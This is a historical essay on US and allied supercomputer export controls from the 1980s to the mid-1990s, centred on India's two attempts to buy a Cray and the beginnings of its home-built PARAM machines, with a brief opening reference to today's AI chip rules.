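# Supercomputer export denials to developing states, their responses, and what they suggest about AI chip rules

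## Why the United States controlled supercomputers, and how the controls worked

A supercomputer is one of the fastest general-purpose scientific computers of its day. From the mid-1980s the United States refused, delayed or attached conditions to sales of supercomputers to India, Brazil, China and other states outside its alliances, mainly because officials feared that the buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. Some buyers bargained, some accepted the conditions, and some built their own, of which India's PARAM is the best known. American controls on chips for artificial intelligence (AI) are a modern counterpart. A US rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups for access to those chips, but the government never enforced it.

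Supercomputers are dual-use goods, meaning that the same model can serve civilian users, such as a weather service or an oil company, and military ones, such as a weapons laboratory. For most destinations, the American government therefore required sellers to apply for an export licence for each sale, rather than banning exports outright. A licence could carry safeguards, which were conditions on who could use the machine and for what, with some means of checking.

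### What made the machines controllable

In the mid-1980s the typical supercomputer was a Cray. The American company Cray Research released its first machines in the mid-1970s, and its Cray-1 had a theoretical peak speed of 160 million floating-point (decimal-number) operations per second, or 160 MFLOPS. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, describes the supercomputers of that era as machines built in small numbers and costing tens of millions of dollars each.

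A Cray was a vector computer, with one or a few very fast custom processors that applied one operation to long rows of numbers. To add two columns of a thousand figures, an ordinary processor performs a thousand separate additions, while a vector processor takes one instruction and streams the columns through its adding circuit. This design suits physical simulation, because a model of air flow or a shock wave repeats the same arithmetic at every point of a grid. A parallel computer instead splits a problem among many cheaper processors that work at once. The main difficulty is then in the software rather than the hardware, because the software has to divide the work and pass results between processors without leaving most of them idle.

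Vector machines were about as easy to control as any advanced product could be. A buyer could hardly acquire and run one in secret, because the early machines were large, manufacturers made few of them, and they needed the vendor's support for years (Johnston, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, 1998). Large machines also tended to need liquid cooling and special power supplies. Cray sold directly to its customers and its staff helped install and operate the machines, so the company knew where each one was. In *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990), Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, counted about 140 Crays in the United States and about 100 in developed and allied countries. That total was small enough for a licensing office to track. Goodman and colleagues know of few cases in which a country of concern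 covertly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War, although the most successful cases would have remained secret.

The parts of a parallel computer were harder to control. The transputer, a microprocessor from the British firm INMOS, had communication links built into the chip, so engineers could easily wire many of them together. *High-Performance Computing*, a 1994 joint American and Russian paper by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, reports that INMOS and its successor had made more than a million transputers, that a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of them, and that nearly two dozen firms resold them in complete systems. A few hundred transputers had a theoretical peak of several hundred MFLOPS, well above the Cray-1. To stop buyers from combining the chips, an exporter would have had to disable the built-in links.

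Peak speed, however, is only the hardware's theoretical maximum, and sustained speed on real programs depends on software. Intel spent hundreds of man-years on the system software for its parallel machines, and Goodman, Levin and colleagues judged the hardware "all but useless" without it. They concluded that Western governments could no longer control the chips but could still, for a while, control the more sophisticated software. A state that chose the parallel route could buy processors almost anywhere but had to write the software itself.

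### CoCom and the licensing departments

The oldest part of the control system was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the Western allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with communist states. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces it to an understanding of November 1949 that the founders probably never wrote down. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France, and Japan joined in 1953. It was not based on a treaty and had no enforcement power.

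CoCom controlled exports through three lists, which covered munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with possible military uses, notably computers. A member whose firm wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist state had to ask the committee in Paris for a one-time exception, which any member could block because decisions had to be unanimous. The United States was reputed to be the strictest member, but it accounted for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that computers were the reason, since American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers.

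CoCom relaxed its controls on ordinary computers in the following decade. At a meeting in Versailles, members agreed to lift controls on some of the less sophisticated machines and to spend more on enforcing the rest (Lachica and Browning, 1988, *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*). CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gave no member a veto over another's sales.

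For India and Brazil, the decisive controls were US export licences and, from 1984, an understanding between the United States and Japan. China also faced CoCom's embargo, which was aimed at communist states.

The US Commerce Department issued the licences under the Export Administration Act. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed one, and decisions varied with the politics of the day. The Ford administration let Control Data, another American manufacturer, sell several Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled a number of large sales over Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan. In January 1985 Commerce dropped the licence requirement for personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT, because nobody could track millions of small machines made all over the world. The most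 powerful computers remained controlled, and an interagency working group under Commerce negotiated each sale with the handful of manufacturers.

The departments in that process disagreed. In 1990, by Milhollin's account in the Wisconsin Academy Review, Commerce and State favoured supercomputer sales to Brazil, Israel and India, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed them with help from the Pentagon and the Energy Department. Opponents could point to Commerce's own regulations, which listed five tests of a country's non-proliferation record: membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspection of all its nuclear activities, a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, public support for non-proliferation, and general cooperation on the issue. According to Milhollin, the three countries failed all five.

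These alignments did not last. In the late 1980s the Pentagon had delayed or weakened several attempts to relax the rules. By 1995 it was urging the White House to relax them for China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan, according to *Japan should refuse American pressure to decontrol supercomputers*, an appeal from Milhollin's own organisation, the Wisconsin Project. Exporters complained less about refusals than about how long referrals between departments took. India's two attempts to buy a Cray, between 1985 and 1993, became their standard example.

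When the departments agreed to a sale, they relied on safeguards. A licence could require round-the-clock surveillance of the machine, software that recorded every job for later audit, or limits on who could enter the room. Such conditions work well for a computer with one task, such as a weather bureau's machine that runs one forecasting program on one kind of data, because any other job stands out in the log. Milhollin objected to university machines with many users, because calculating air flow around an aircraft's nose is basically the same as calculating it around a missile's. Officials of the Energy Department's laboratories took a similar view in interviews for *Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. They said that it is easy to hide what a computer is doing and that a proper check would require costly, intrusive work by experts.

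### The arrangement with Japan

In the early 1980s Japanese firms began to build machines that competed with Cray's. A buyer refused by the United States could then order from Japan instead, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to regulate exports jointly. For seven years they coordinated sales of about ten of the fastest computers, which were listed by name, and added new models that exceeded 100 MFLOPS. The US government published no regulation. The Commerce Department told manufacturers informally what counted as a supercomputer and which safeguards each sale would need. According to Goodman and colleagues, the manufacturers came to regard the decisions as arbitrary. The manufacturers also suspected Japan of holding its own firms to a looser standard.

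Because the terms were not published, it is hard to say exactly which countries the United States and Japan first meant to restrict. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the minutes of an interagency meeting, mentions an existing international regime that barred nationals of the CoCom-embargoed countries from access to the machines, which is a Cold War concern. Milhollin wrote that Japan and the United States agreed in 1984, and again in 1986, to sell no supercomputers to developing countries that had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The arrangement may well have served both purposes, but the evidence here for the nonproliferation purpose comes from a campaigner who was arguing that Washington was about to break its promise.

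From 1990, as the Soviet bloc fell apart, the emphasis shifted to weapons proliferation. The Bush administration launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required exporters to get a licence whenever the Commerce Department gave notice that a buyer might intend an item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. The discovery of secret weapons programmes in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the case for these controls. Senator John Glenn, the leading advocate of tight computer controls in Congress, had warned in 1989 that a state could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device, which computer simulation made plausible.

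Between March and June 1991, the United States and Japan changed their arrangement to match, replacing the list of named machines with a general definition. The White House announcement, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), gave the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles as the reason for control and named states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of countries that would face strict safeguards. The two governments would consult before every sale to such a country and might still refuse some licence applications, depending on the destination and the circumstances. Procedures became simpler for Western Europe and Japan, which took most American exports. In a message to Congress in March 1992, President Bush still also cited the older military reasons of code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare.

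The Commerce Department turned this into a graded scale in 1992. Sales between the two supplier states needed no safeguards. Major allies such as Britain faced minimal requirements, a group that included South Korea and Sweden had to submit a safeguards plan, and another group also needed a certificate from the importing government. Countries such as Iran could expect a refusal.

Japan was the more cautious partner, at least in its formal positions. According to Milhollin, Japan wanted to keep the limit at 100 MFLOPS in 1990, while the Commerce Department wanted several hundred. The Wisconsin Project reported that in July 1995 the State Department sent other agencies a memo proposing that the United States end the arrangement unless Japan agreed to loosen its controls.

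### Measures and thresholds

Export rules for supercomputers needed a measure of performance to define which machines they covered. MFLOPS worked for scientific machines but was a poor measure of computers that spent their time on other kinds of operation. In June 1990 CoCom adopted a calculated rating called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula takes the rate at which each part of the hardware can execute operations, floating-point or not, adjusts it for word length (the number of bits the machine handles at a time) and gives a little weight to internal bandwidth. For scientific machines the result roughly equals the MFLOPS figure. Because the rating depends only on the hardware, an official can calculate it from a specification sheet, but it does not show how fast the computer runs any real program.

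Accounts of the thresholds often mix proposals with rules in force. The sequence up to 1995 ran as follows.

| Date | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1991 | 100 MFLOPS | Unpublished working limit under the arrangement with Japan |
| December 1988 | 160 MFLOPS | First published definition, a Commerce proposal |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 MFLOPS | Revised proposal, with safeguards depending mainly on destination |
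| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | American aim for new talks with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | In force until January 1996 |

Johnston treats the 2,000 MTOPS level of 1993 as a change already made, and says that lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then cut it to 1,500. Goodman and colleagues describe 2,000 as a goal that American negotiators failed to reach in talks with Japan that autumn. Their version fits better with GAO's account, which gives 1,500 as the level immediately before the January 1996 rule that divided countries into four tiers.

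The limit had risen fifteenfold in a decade, if one takes MFLOPS and MTOPS as roughly equal, and the industry still found it too low. By 1993 makers of desktop workstations were running into the 195 MTOPS limit, and when President Clinton visited the workstation company Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to raise it. In the Stanford study, Goodman and colleagues proposed that the government identify the most powerful computer whose spread it could no longer control, then the least demanding military applications that needed more power than that, and set the limit between the two. For mid-1995 they put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, about three times the limit in force, and the first cluster of military research applications above it at around 7,000. GAO later faulted the study for offering no empirical evidence that machines at the lower level were in fact beyond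 control.

### What a supercomputer adds to a bomb programme

The controls were based on the assumption that supercomputers made a real difference to a weapons programme. In The Washington Post on 1 April 1990, Milhollin argued against sales to Brazil, Israel and India, and he set out the technical case at more length in the Wisconsin Academy Review the following winter. Designers use the computer to simulate the shock wave that compresses the nuclear material, the multiplication of neutrons in the chain reaction and, for a hydrogen bomb, the behaviour of matter during fusion. They then use the results of an underground test to correct the program, and a good enough program reduces the number of tests they need.

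Milhollin's figures came from the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories. The department estimated that designing the high-explosive part of a nuclear weapon took about 180 physical tests in 1955 and fewer than five around 1990. It had also run the Manhattan Project's design on a Cray supercomputer, which calculated the correct yield in twenty minutes. In the 1940s, nobody could determine that yield without a test. Milhollin conceded that the lack of a supercomputer would not stop a country from making its first atomic bomb. But he argued that supercomputers would help states with little money and few chances to test develop lighter, more efficient warheads and long-range missiles to carry them.

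Advocates of the sales answered that the first nuclear powers had built their bombs before supercomputers existed. Jack Worlton, a computing specialist who had tried to correct common beliefs about the field in his lecture *A Philosophy of Supercomputing* (Worlton, 1981), supported them in a June 1990 technical report on what he called myths about high-performance computers and the manufacture of nuclear weapons. He argued that a state does not need such computers to make nuclear weapons. Milhollin granted this for first bombs, but the argument is weaker against the claim about second and third generations of weapons.

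The Energy Department's numbers support that claim less strongly than they seem to. The laboratories that managed with fewer than five tests in 1990 could also check their programs against decades of earlier test results, so the comparison with 1955 probably overstates how much the computers contributed.

The department came to much the same view in a June 1998 study, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion to the audit of the same name, summarises. The department found that the value of a faster computer depends on the complexity of the weapon and even more on whether the state has good test data. A newly emerging nuclear state could probably produce only simple designs, for which a personal computer is enough. China stood to gain most, particularly under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their May 1998 tests than before.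 Russia had less to gain because it had tested so much, though faster machines could add to its confidence in its existing stockpile.

The government had done far less analysis of supercomputers' military uses outside nuclear weapons. The Pentagon regarded high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare, and Commerce replied that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO found that nobody in the executive branch had determined how particular countries would use the machines for missiles or conventional arms, or at what computing speeds.

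The 1998 findings need some adjustment before they apply to the sales of the 1980s, because personal computers were far more powerful in 1998 than in 1985. Goodman and colleagues estimated that by 1995 a single-processor workstation could match a single-processor Cray of the late 1980s. The link between test data and a supercomputer's usefulness depends less on the date. Supercomputers were of considerable use in bomb design to a state that had carried out a long series of nuclear tests, but of little use to one that had carried out none. When India first tried to buy a Cray in 1985, it had carried out one test, in 1974.

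## India's two attempts to buy a Cray, 1985 to 1993

India tried twice to buy a Cray. The first was for weather forecasting in New Delhi, and after more than two years of negotiation India got a smaller version than it had requested. The second, for the Indian Institute of Science, a research university in Bangalore, was never shipped.

The United States refused one model outright, the two-processor X-MP/24, then offered the one-processor X-MP/14 on condition of strict safeguards. It never refused the Bangalore machine. The administration of George H. W. Bush argued over safeguards for two years without reaching a decision, and India withdrew. Popular accounts still tend to call both cases a denial. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* says India's bid for a weather computer "fell foul of" American export restrictions, and *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram,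 1996) describes the Cray as "denied to India".

### A computer for the monsoon

India and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on technology transfer in November 1984 and settled its procedures in May 1985. These dates come from *Import of advanced technology from USA* (1985), the Indian foreign minister's answer to a question in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. Press reports sometimes date the memorandum to 1985 and credit it to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Reagan personally, as a Reuters dispatch did in March 1987. Indian officials said the supercomputer would be a test of whether Washington was sincere about the memorandum.

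Gandhi raised the matter with Reagan in 1985, over tea at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. The story comes from the memoir of Jagadish Shukla, an Indian-born meteorologist who later set up the machine in New Delhi. According to a review of the memoir on Magzter, Reagan agreed, and kept his word when his National Security Council and other agencies tried to talk him out of it. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*, which also reports Shukla's recollections, dates Gandhi's request to 1987, but that is too late because the negotiators had a tentative agreement by the end of 1986. Reuters wrote in March 1987 that India had been trying to buy a supercomputer for more than two years, so Indian officials had probably begun asking before the two leaders spoke.

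India wanted the computer mainly to forecast the summer monsoon, on which most of its farming depended. Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former senior Indian official, recalls that the scientists who briefed Gandhi used regression models, which look for statistical links between rainfall and a few other variables. A physics-based model requires far more arithmetic because it divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates, in short time steps, how air, heat and moisture move between the points. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986, reported that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, or over six days, which made the forecast of little use to farmers.

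At this stage, American officials seem to have worried most about the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. The Christian Science Monitor reported their fear that the technology would reach the Soviet Union despite Indian assurances, and Reuters described the talks on safeguards as an effort to keep it from the eastern bloc. CIA documents declassified in 2012 show the same concern, according to ThePrint, which calls India's nuclear research only the "ostensible" reason for the conditions. Nuclear weapons were still part of the argument, since India had already tested a device and Pakistan was reportedly close to having one. American officials also doubted that India would keep the machine away from defence work aimed at Pakistan, their main ally in the region.

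The sale would also set a precedent, because no developing country's government had a modern supercomputer and India was not an ally. Reuters counted about 300 modern supercomputer installations worldwide, all in North America, Western Europe and Japan. There was at least one exception, since the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* noted that the Arabian-American Oil Company had bought an X-MP/14.

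### Who would run the machine

The United States at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspectors to visit without warning. The operators could watch what the machine was running, and surprise visits would leave no time to alter the logs. India objected that both conditions infringed its sovereignty, and the talks were deadlocked for about a year.

During the deadlock India looked at a Japanese machine instead. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the Indian sale, and within weeks Washington was complaining that the Japanese were not keeping to them. Milhollin describes a joint ban on sales to developing countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India was the leading example of such a country, so if the two suppliers were setting rules for competing to sell there, the ban can hardly have been absolute, at least in practice.

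In December 1986, negotiators led by Robert Dean for the United States and A. P. Venkateswaran for India reached a tentative agreement on safeguards. The terms were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. People close to the talks told Reuters that both delegations had conceded more than their instructions allowed and had gone home to consult.

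Neither government was certain to approve the sale. In Washington, the State Department wanted better relations with India, but defence officials made up most of the opposition. Indian officials also feared that the scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran, which had just broken, would delay a White House decision. An American proposal to sell Pakistan aircraft equipped with early-warning radar had already soured relations. In India, critics questioned whether the country needed the machine and objected to Gandhi's reliance on imported Western technology.

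The safeguards agreement also did not settle which computer India would get. India wanted at least two of the latest machines from Cray or its competitor Control Data, while some American officials preferred to sell older ones. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said that if the Americans were throwing a machine "into the garbage pit", India would not pull it out.

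### The smaller machine

On 25 March 1987 Ambassador John Gunther Dean brought Gandhi a letter from Reagan agreeing to the sale, subject to a safeguards agreement. ThePrint's *Delayed rains, a supercomputer & Rajiv Gandhi under pressure*, which reconstructs the affair from newspapers of the time, quotes the letter. On 27 March The New York Times reported that the machine offered was less powerful than the one India had requested. An Indian official told Reuters that, if so, the Americans "have not been sensitive to Indian concerns". The American embassy replied that India would get a powerful supercomputer "relevant to its needs", but declined to say whether it was the one India had requested.

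The downgrade from the X-MP/24 to the X-MP/14 removed one of two processors and left the memory unchanged. In Cray's model names, the first digit is the number of processors and the second is the memory in millions of words. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado ran a four-processor X-MP with a peak of 941 MFLOPS, or about 235 MFLOPS per processor, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP*. At that rate, India had asked for a peak of roughly 470 MFLOPS and got half of it. The smaller machine was still faster than the Cray-1 and more than twice as fast as the threshold for American and Japanese controls.

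The loss in daily use was probably less than half. Most programs of the time were written for one processor and ran at the same speed on either model. NCAR scientists first adapted their climate model to several processors in early 1987, when it ran 3.7 times faster on all four than on one. Similar work would have let a second processor nearly halve the time of an Indian forecast. The centre could also have used the second processor to run another job at the same time, without adapting the program. If the five hours quoted in 1986 assumed two processors working together, one processor needed about ten hours, which is still soon enough for a ten-day forecast.

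Reuters, summarising the New York Times report, described the X-MP/14 as "generations inferior" to the machine India wanted. That was wrong if the comparison was with the X-MP/24. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told parliament in November 1987 that the two models contained exactly the same technology and identical processors. His answer, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), also confirms that the United States refused to export the X-MP/24, which it did not consider "releasable". Singh had a purchase to defend, but his technical description agrees with what is known of Cray's range.

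India may have received a two-processor cabinet with only one processor in it. *Cray System past and present locations*, a list kept by a website on the company's history, gives the Indian weather machine's serial number as 441. The serial number key in *Cray Research and Cray computers FAQ Part 3* (Gannett, 1999) assigns the 400s to two-processor X-MPs. Other buyers, including Volkswagen, had one-processor machines with numbers in that range. This is only an inference, because enthusiasts compiled both documents and both contain inconsistencies. If it is correct, the machine that Washington refused to release differed from the one India received only in having an extra set of circuit boards.

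In the summer of 1987, monsoon rainfall was 19 per cent below normal, and drought reached about two-thirds of the country. The drought made it harder for Gandhi to return from a planned visit to Washington without a weather computer, even though a ten-day forecast could not have predicted the failure of a whole season. In October, days before the visit, Ambassador Dean and India's foreign secretary signed two agreements in New Delhi. One covered the sale of the X-MP/14, and the other set guidelines for future American computer exports to India.

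Gandhi presented the smaller machine as a first step. In an October 1987 letter to Reagan, now declassified and held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he wrote that the supercomputer and India's Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter that India was developing with American help, had acquired "a special symbolic status". He was confident that the model on offer would be "a precursor of greater cooperation" and hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements", conceding that the X-MP/14 did not meet them. A month later Singh told parliament that the machine did meet India's requirements, and that the two governments would consult regularly so that American supercomputer exports kept pace with advancing technology. Reagan was content to close the matter, announcing in *Remarks Following Discussions With Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi of India* (1987) that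 the technology memorandum "has been implemented".

Reports of the price differ by a factor of two. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor gave $15 million and The New York Times reported up to $20 million. The White House spokesman put the X-MP/14 at $20 million in October 1987. According to Shukla's memoir, India paid the full list price of about $10 million. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) gives 200 million rupees, or about $15 million at the 1987 exchange rate of about 13 rupees to the dollar.

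The highest reported price is for the smaller machine, so the change of model does not explain why the reported prices differ. According to *Cray System past and present locations*, Lockheed, the American aircraft maker, paid about $10 million for a two-processor X-MP delivered in January 1986. Shukla's figure is therefore plausible for the computer alone. The larger sums may include disks, spare parts and years of support, but none of the reports breaks them down.

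Ahluwalia gives two reasons why Washington agreed to a sale: Gandhi had set the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to work on an Indian supercomputer, and the Cray model was getting old. C-DAC itself cannot have influenced the decision, because India founded it in 1988 and Reagan had approved a sale by March 1987, though American officials may already have heard of Indian plans. The model's age is a more convincing reason, because the first X-MP was already on Cray's factory floor in August 1982. Shukla gives a political explanation. He says that Reagan wanted India to have the computer while the security agencies tried to deny it. He also says he was told that India had to buy "a very ordinary computer" at full price to secure other technology agreements, including the one for the fighter aircraft.

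### Safeguards at the weather centre

The X-MP/14 went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi. Shukla, who calls the conditions there humiliating, remembers that high fences and layers of guards with rifles protected the building and that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. He was the only person of Indian origin with access, and he acted as go-between for the American staff and the Indian forecasters.

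Shukla's account is hard to reconcile with reports from December 1986 that the United States had stopped insisting on American operators. The United States may have renewed the demand after the tentative agreement, when the Pentagon gave its views. Or the compromise may have depended on who employed the Americans, since the manufacturer's maintenance staff would offend Indian sovereignty less than US government officials. Forecasters could also use the computer without being beside it, so India could say that its own scientists ran the forecasts while Americans controlled the room. The agreement's text would settle the question. Shukla was recalling events decades later, but Martin and Raghuram reported in 1996 that the machine had been under "direct US security" until 1994, which supports his account.

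According to the Indian press, the safeguards kept out military users, as intended, at least once. In May 1992 the Times of India complained of "American highhandedness" after the weather centre turned away Indian aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on the Light Combat Aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray officials later cited the story as evidence that safeguards worked.

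The incident supports Cray only in part. The engineers seem to have asked openly for time on the computer, and they were refused. Refusing an open request is much easier than catching a user who disguises a missile calculation as something else, which was the danger that Milhollin and the Energy Department's laboratories had in mind. The incident also confirms the Americans' suspicion in 1986 that Indian weapons designers would want to use a computer bought for monsoon forecasting. The Indian grievance has some merit too, because one of the two projects was the aircraft that the United States was itself helping India to develop, and which Gandhi had paired with the supercomputer in his letter to Reagan.

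### The machine for the Indian Institute of Science

By 1990 Cray had a second Indian order, from the Indian Institute of Science, for a $10 million machine. The company built the machine before it had an export licence. JTA's *U.S. Administration Contemplating Not Selling Supercomputer to Israel* reports that one of the Indian Institutes of Technology was also seeking a Cray, and lists the request beside others from Israel and Brazil.

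These buyers were harder to approve than a weather bureau. Milhollin wrote in The Washington Post in April 1990 that both institutes were studying supersonic combustion and the stresses on rocket bodies, and that one project modelled how solid rocket fuel performs. India's first intermediate-range missile, launched in 1989, used a first stage from the country's civilian space programme, so research on space rockets could be applied directly to weapons. The CIA director had also told Congress in May 1989 that India appeared to be working on a hydrogen bomb.

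Milhollin doubted that India would respect any safeguards it signed. To import two American reactors for its Tarapur power station, India had promised to use their plutonium only for peaceful purposes. By his account, it was now threatening to declare itself free to use that plutonium, enough for about 320 Nagasaki-type bombs, in weapons. He also accused the Bush administration of reversing Reagan's policy of keeping supercomputers from countries trying to get the bomb, but this charge was weaker, because Reagan had approved the weather centre's X-MP/14 less than three years earlier.

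*Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) gives the fullest account of what followed. For two years the administration could not decide how to keep India from diverting the machine to work on nuclear weapons and missiles. Arms control specialists in the government held up the licence, encouraged by non-proliferation campaigners outside it. The Pentagon seems to have changed its position. Milhollin wrote in April 1990 that it favoured the sales, after vetoing all of them under Reagan, but by the following winter he counted it among the opponents.

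The substance of the dispute had changed little since 1986. The United States proposed to station Cray representatives at the institute to make sure that nobody used the computer for weapons, and the Indian government balked. This detail comes from a March 1993 industry newsletter, reposted to an internet discussion group as *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993). India had apparently accepted a very similar arrangement at the weather centre. But the institute had many users, and would have had to let an American company's staff look over all their work.

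India pulled out in December 1992. Three months later, Auerbach described the computer standing in Cray's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels removed, while the company used its insides to test replacement parts for other machines. Cray could not find another buyer. The technology was by then eleven years old, and according to Halan's newsletter, customers could buy a newer, lower-end Cray for the same price.

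Sources differ on which model it was. Auerbach gives only Cray's number for it, 1205. The newsletter calls it an X-MP, and the website that reprints Auerbach's article calls it an X-MP/EA, a late version of the X-MP with room for more memory. It was almost certainly an X-MP/EA, because Gannett's key assigns the 1200s to X-MP/EAs with two processors. The list of Cray locations includes numbers 1201 to 1204 and 1206 to 1209, all X-MP or X-MP/EA models, but omits 1205, as one would expect for a machine that never reached a customer.

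The number of processors in the Cray that the institute ordered is less certain. Half of the eight neighbouring machines on the list had one processor, although the series had room for two. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM, India's home-built parallel computer, was 28 times as powerful as the institute's Cray. The newsletter gives that PARAM's peak as 6 GFLOPS (6,000 MFLOPS), which implies about 214 MFLOPS for the Cray. This is close to the 235 MFLOPS of a single X-MP processor and less than half of what two would provide. The order was therefore probably for an X-MP/EA with one processor, which would have given the institute about the same peak speed as the weather centre already had. If so, Washington spent two years debating whether to allow the institute a level of performance that it had released to the weather centre in 1987.

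### The verdicts

On the American side, only opponents of the sale defended the way it had ended. Willard Workman, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce who had worked on export controls in government, called it a "horror story" that hurt both American business and non-proliferation. He said the idea that the United States was the only supplier of supercomputers "went out with the buggy whip". Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, said the government had "essentially created competition for Cray". An Indian customer could now buy a domestic machine that was cheaper and did not use up foreign currency. Kjaer still considered the Cray better, but not by enough to overcome Indian anger at giving up control over its use.

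Milhollin called the outcome a victory. He said the fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy", and argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

The dates do not support either side's claim about what caused PARAM. Kjaer blamed the licensing battle, and Milhollin took credit for forcing India to build it. But India decided on its national programme in 1987 and introduced the first PARAM in 1991, while the argument over the Bangalore machine was still going on. Only the earlier negotiation, over the weather computer, can have prompted the programme. The failed sale of 1992 instead removed a competitor from PARAM's home market.

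Milhollin's comparison with guns assumes that the Cray was the more dangerous machine, but its peak speed was far lower than the other machine's. He could reply that peak speed is a poor guide to how a parallel computer performs on real programs, and Kjaer's own praise of the Cray gives him some support. The comparison may therefore hold for the programs that weapons designers cared about, but the peak figures alone cannot show that it does.

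Workman's point about non-proliferation is the more serious challenge to the policy. A Cray in Bangalore would have come with conditions, and its maker would have known, or at least could have found out, what it was running. India could use a PARAM in its nuclear programme without asking anyone and could sell others to Iran, Iraq or Libya. Auerbach raised that possibility, though none of the foreign customers in the article was such a country. The argument is incomplete, however, because India already had PARAM by the time it withdrew. Approval of the Cray would have given it a second machine under safeguards while PARAM remained free of them. By 1992 it was too late to prevent that, but an early sale on acceptable terms might have done so if it had come before India committed itself to building its own machine.

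### What the delay did

The Bangalore case suggests that a long delay can be worse than a refusal for everyone except the opponents of a sale. If the licence had been promptly refused in 1990, Cray could have offered the machine to another buyer while the design still had some value, and the institute could have spent its money elsewhere. Prompt approval would have given India a useful, though ageing, computer. Instead, the dispute went on so long that even a licence granted at the end of 1992 would have been for a computer that nobody else wanted to buy at the price.

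Delay also suited the divided departments. Opponents did not have to persuade the president to refuse a friendly government, which would have strained relations, and supporters could keep telling India that the application was alive. Ahluwalia drew a similar lesson from India's later negotiations with Washington over civil nuclear energy, concluding that only a decisive push from the top overcomes a bureaucracy's power to kill a proposal. Reagan had given that push during India's first attempt to buy a Cray, but the Bush administration did not do so during the second. A few years later, under the Clinton administration's looser rules, the Commerce Department approved a far more powerful IBM machine for a supercomputer centre in Bangalore, as Tech Monitor reported.

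Indian accounts of why the country began to build its own computers differ in the same way as the popular histories. Many cite denial, but a more exact paper on the national supercomputing programme, hosted by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, dates the decision to 1987 and gives the major motivation as "the delays in getting a CRAY XMP for weather forecasting". India secured the Cray that same year, and by then it had learned that even a successful purchase could take more than two years, deliver half the requested speed and leave foreigners in charge of the computer room.

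## PARAM and India's other home-built parallel computers

India had a parallel computer running before the United States agreed to sell it a Cray. The National Aeronautical Laboratory (NAL) in Bangalore began its Flosolver project in 1986 and had a four-processor machine working within the year. According to *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, a survey Patnaik wrote at the Indian Institute of Science in the mid-1990s, NAL started the project because it needed to calculate airflow around aircraft, its UNIVAC mainframe was too slow, and researchers abroad were building similar machines. The survey does not list export controls as a reason.

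The much larger programme that produced PARAM did grow out of the Cray talks, but its dates do not fit the usual account, in which India was responding to a refusal. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked the Department of Electronics for a parallel-processing project in 1986-87, as Business Standard later reported, while the two governments were still negotiating over the weather computer. India created C-DAC, the national computing centre that would build PARAM, in November 1987, a month after signing for the X-MP/14, and formally launched it in August 1988.

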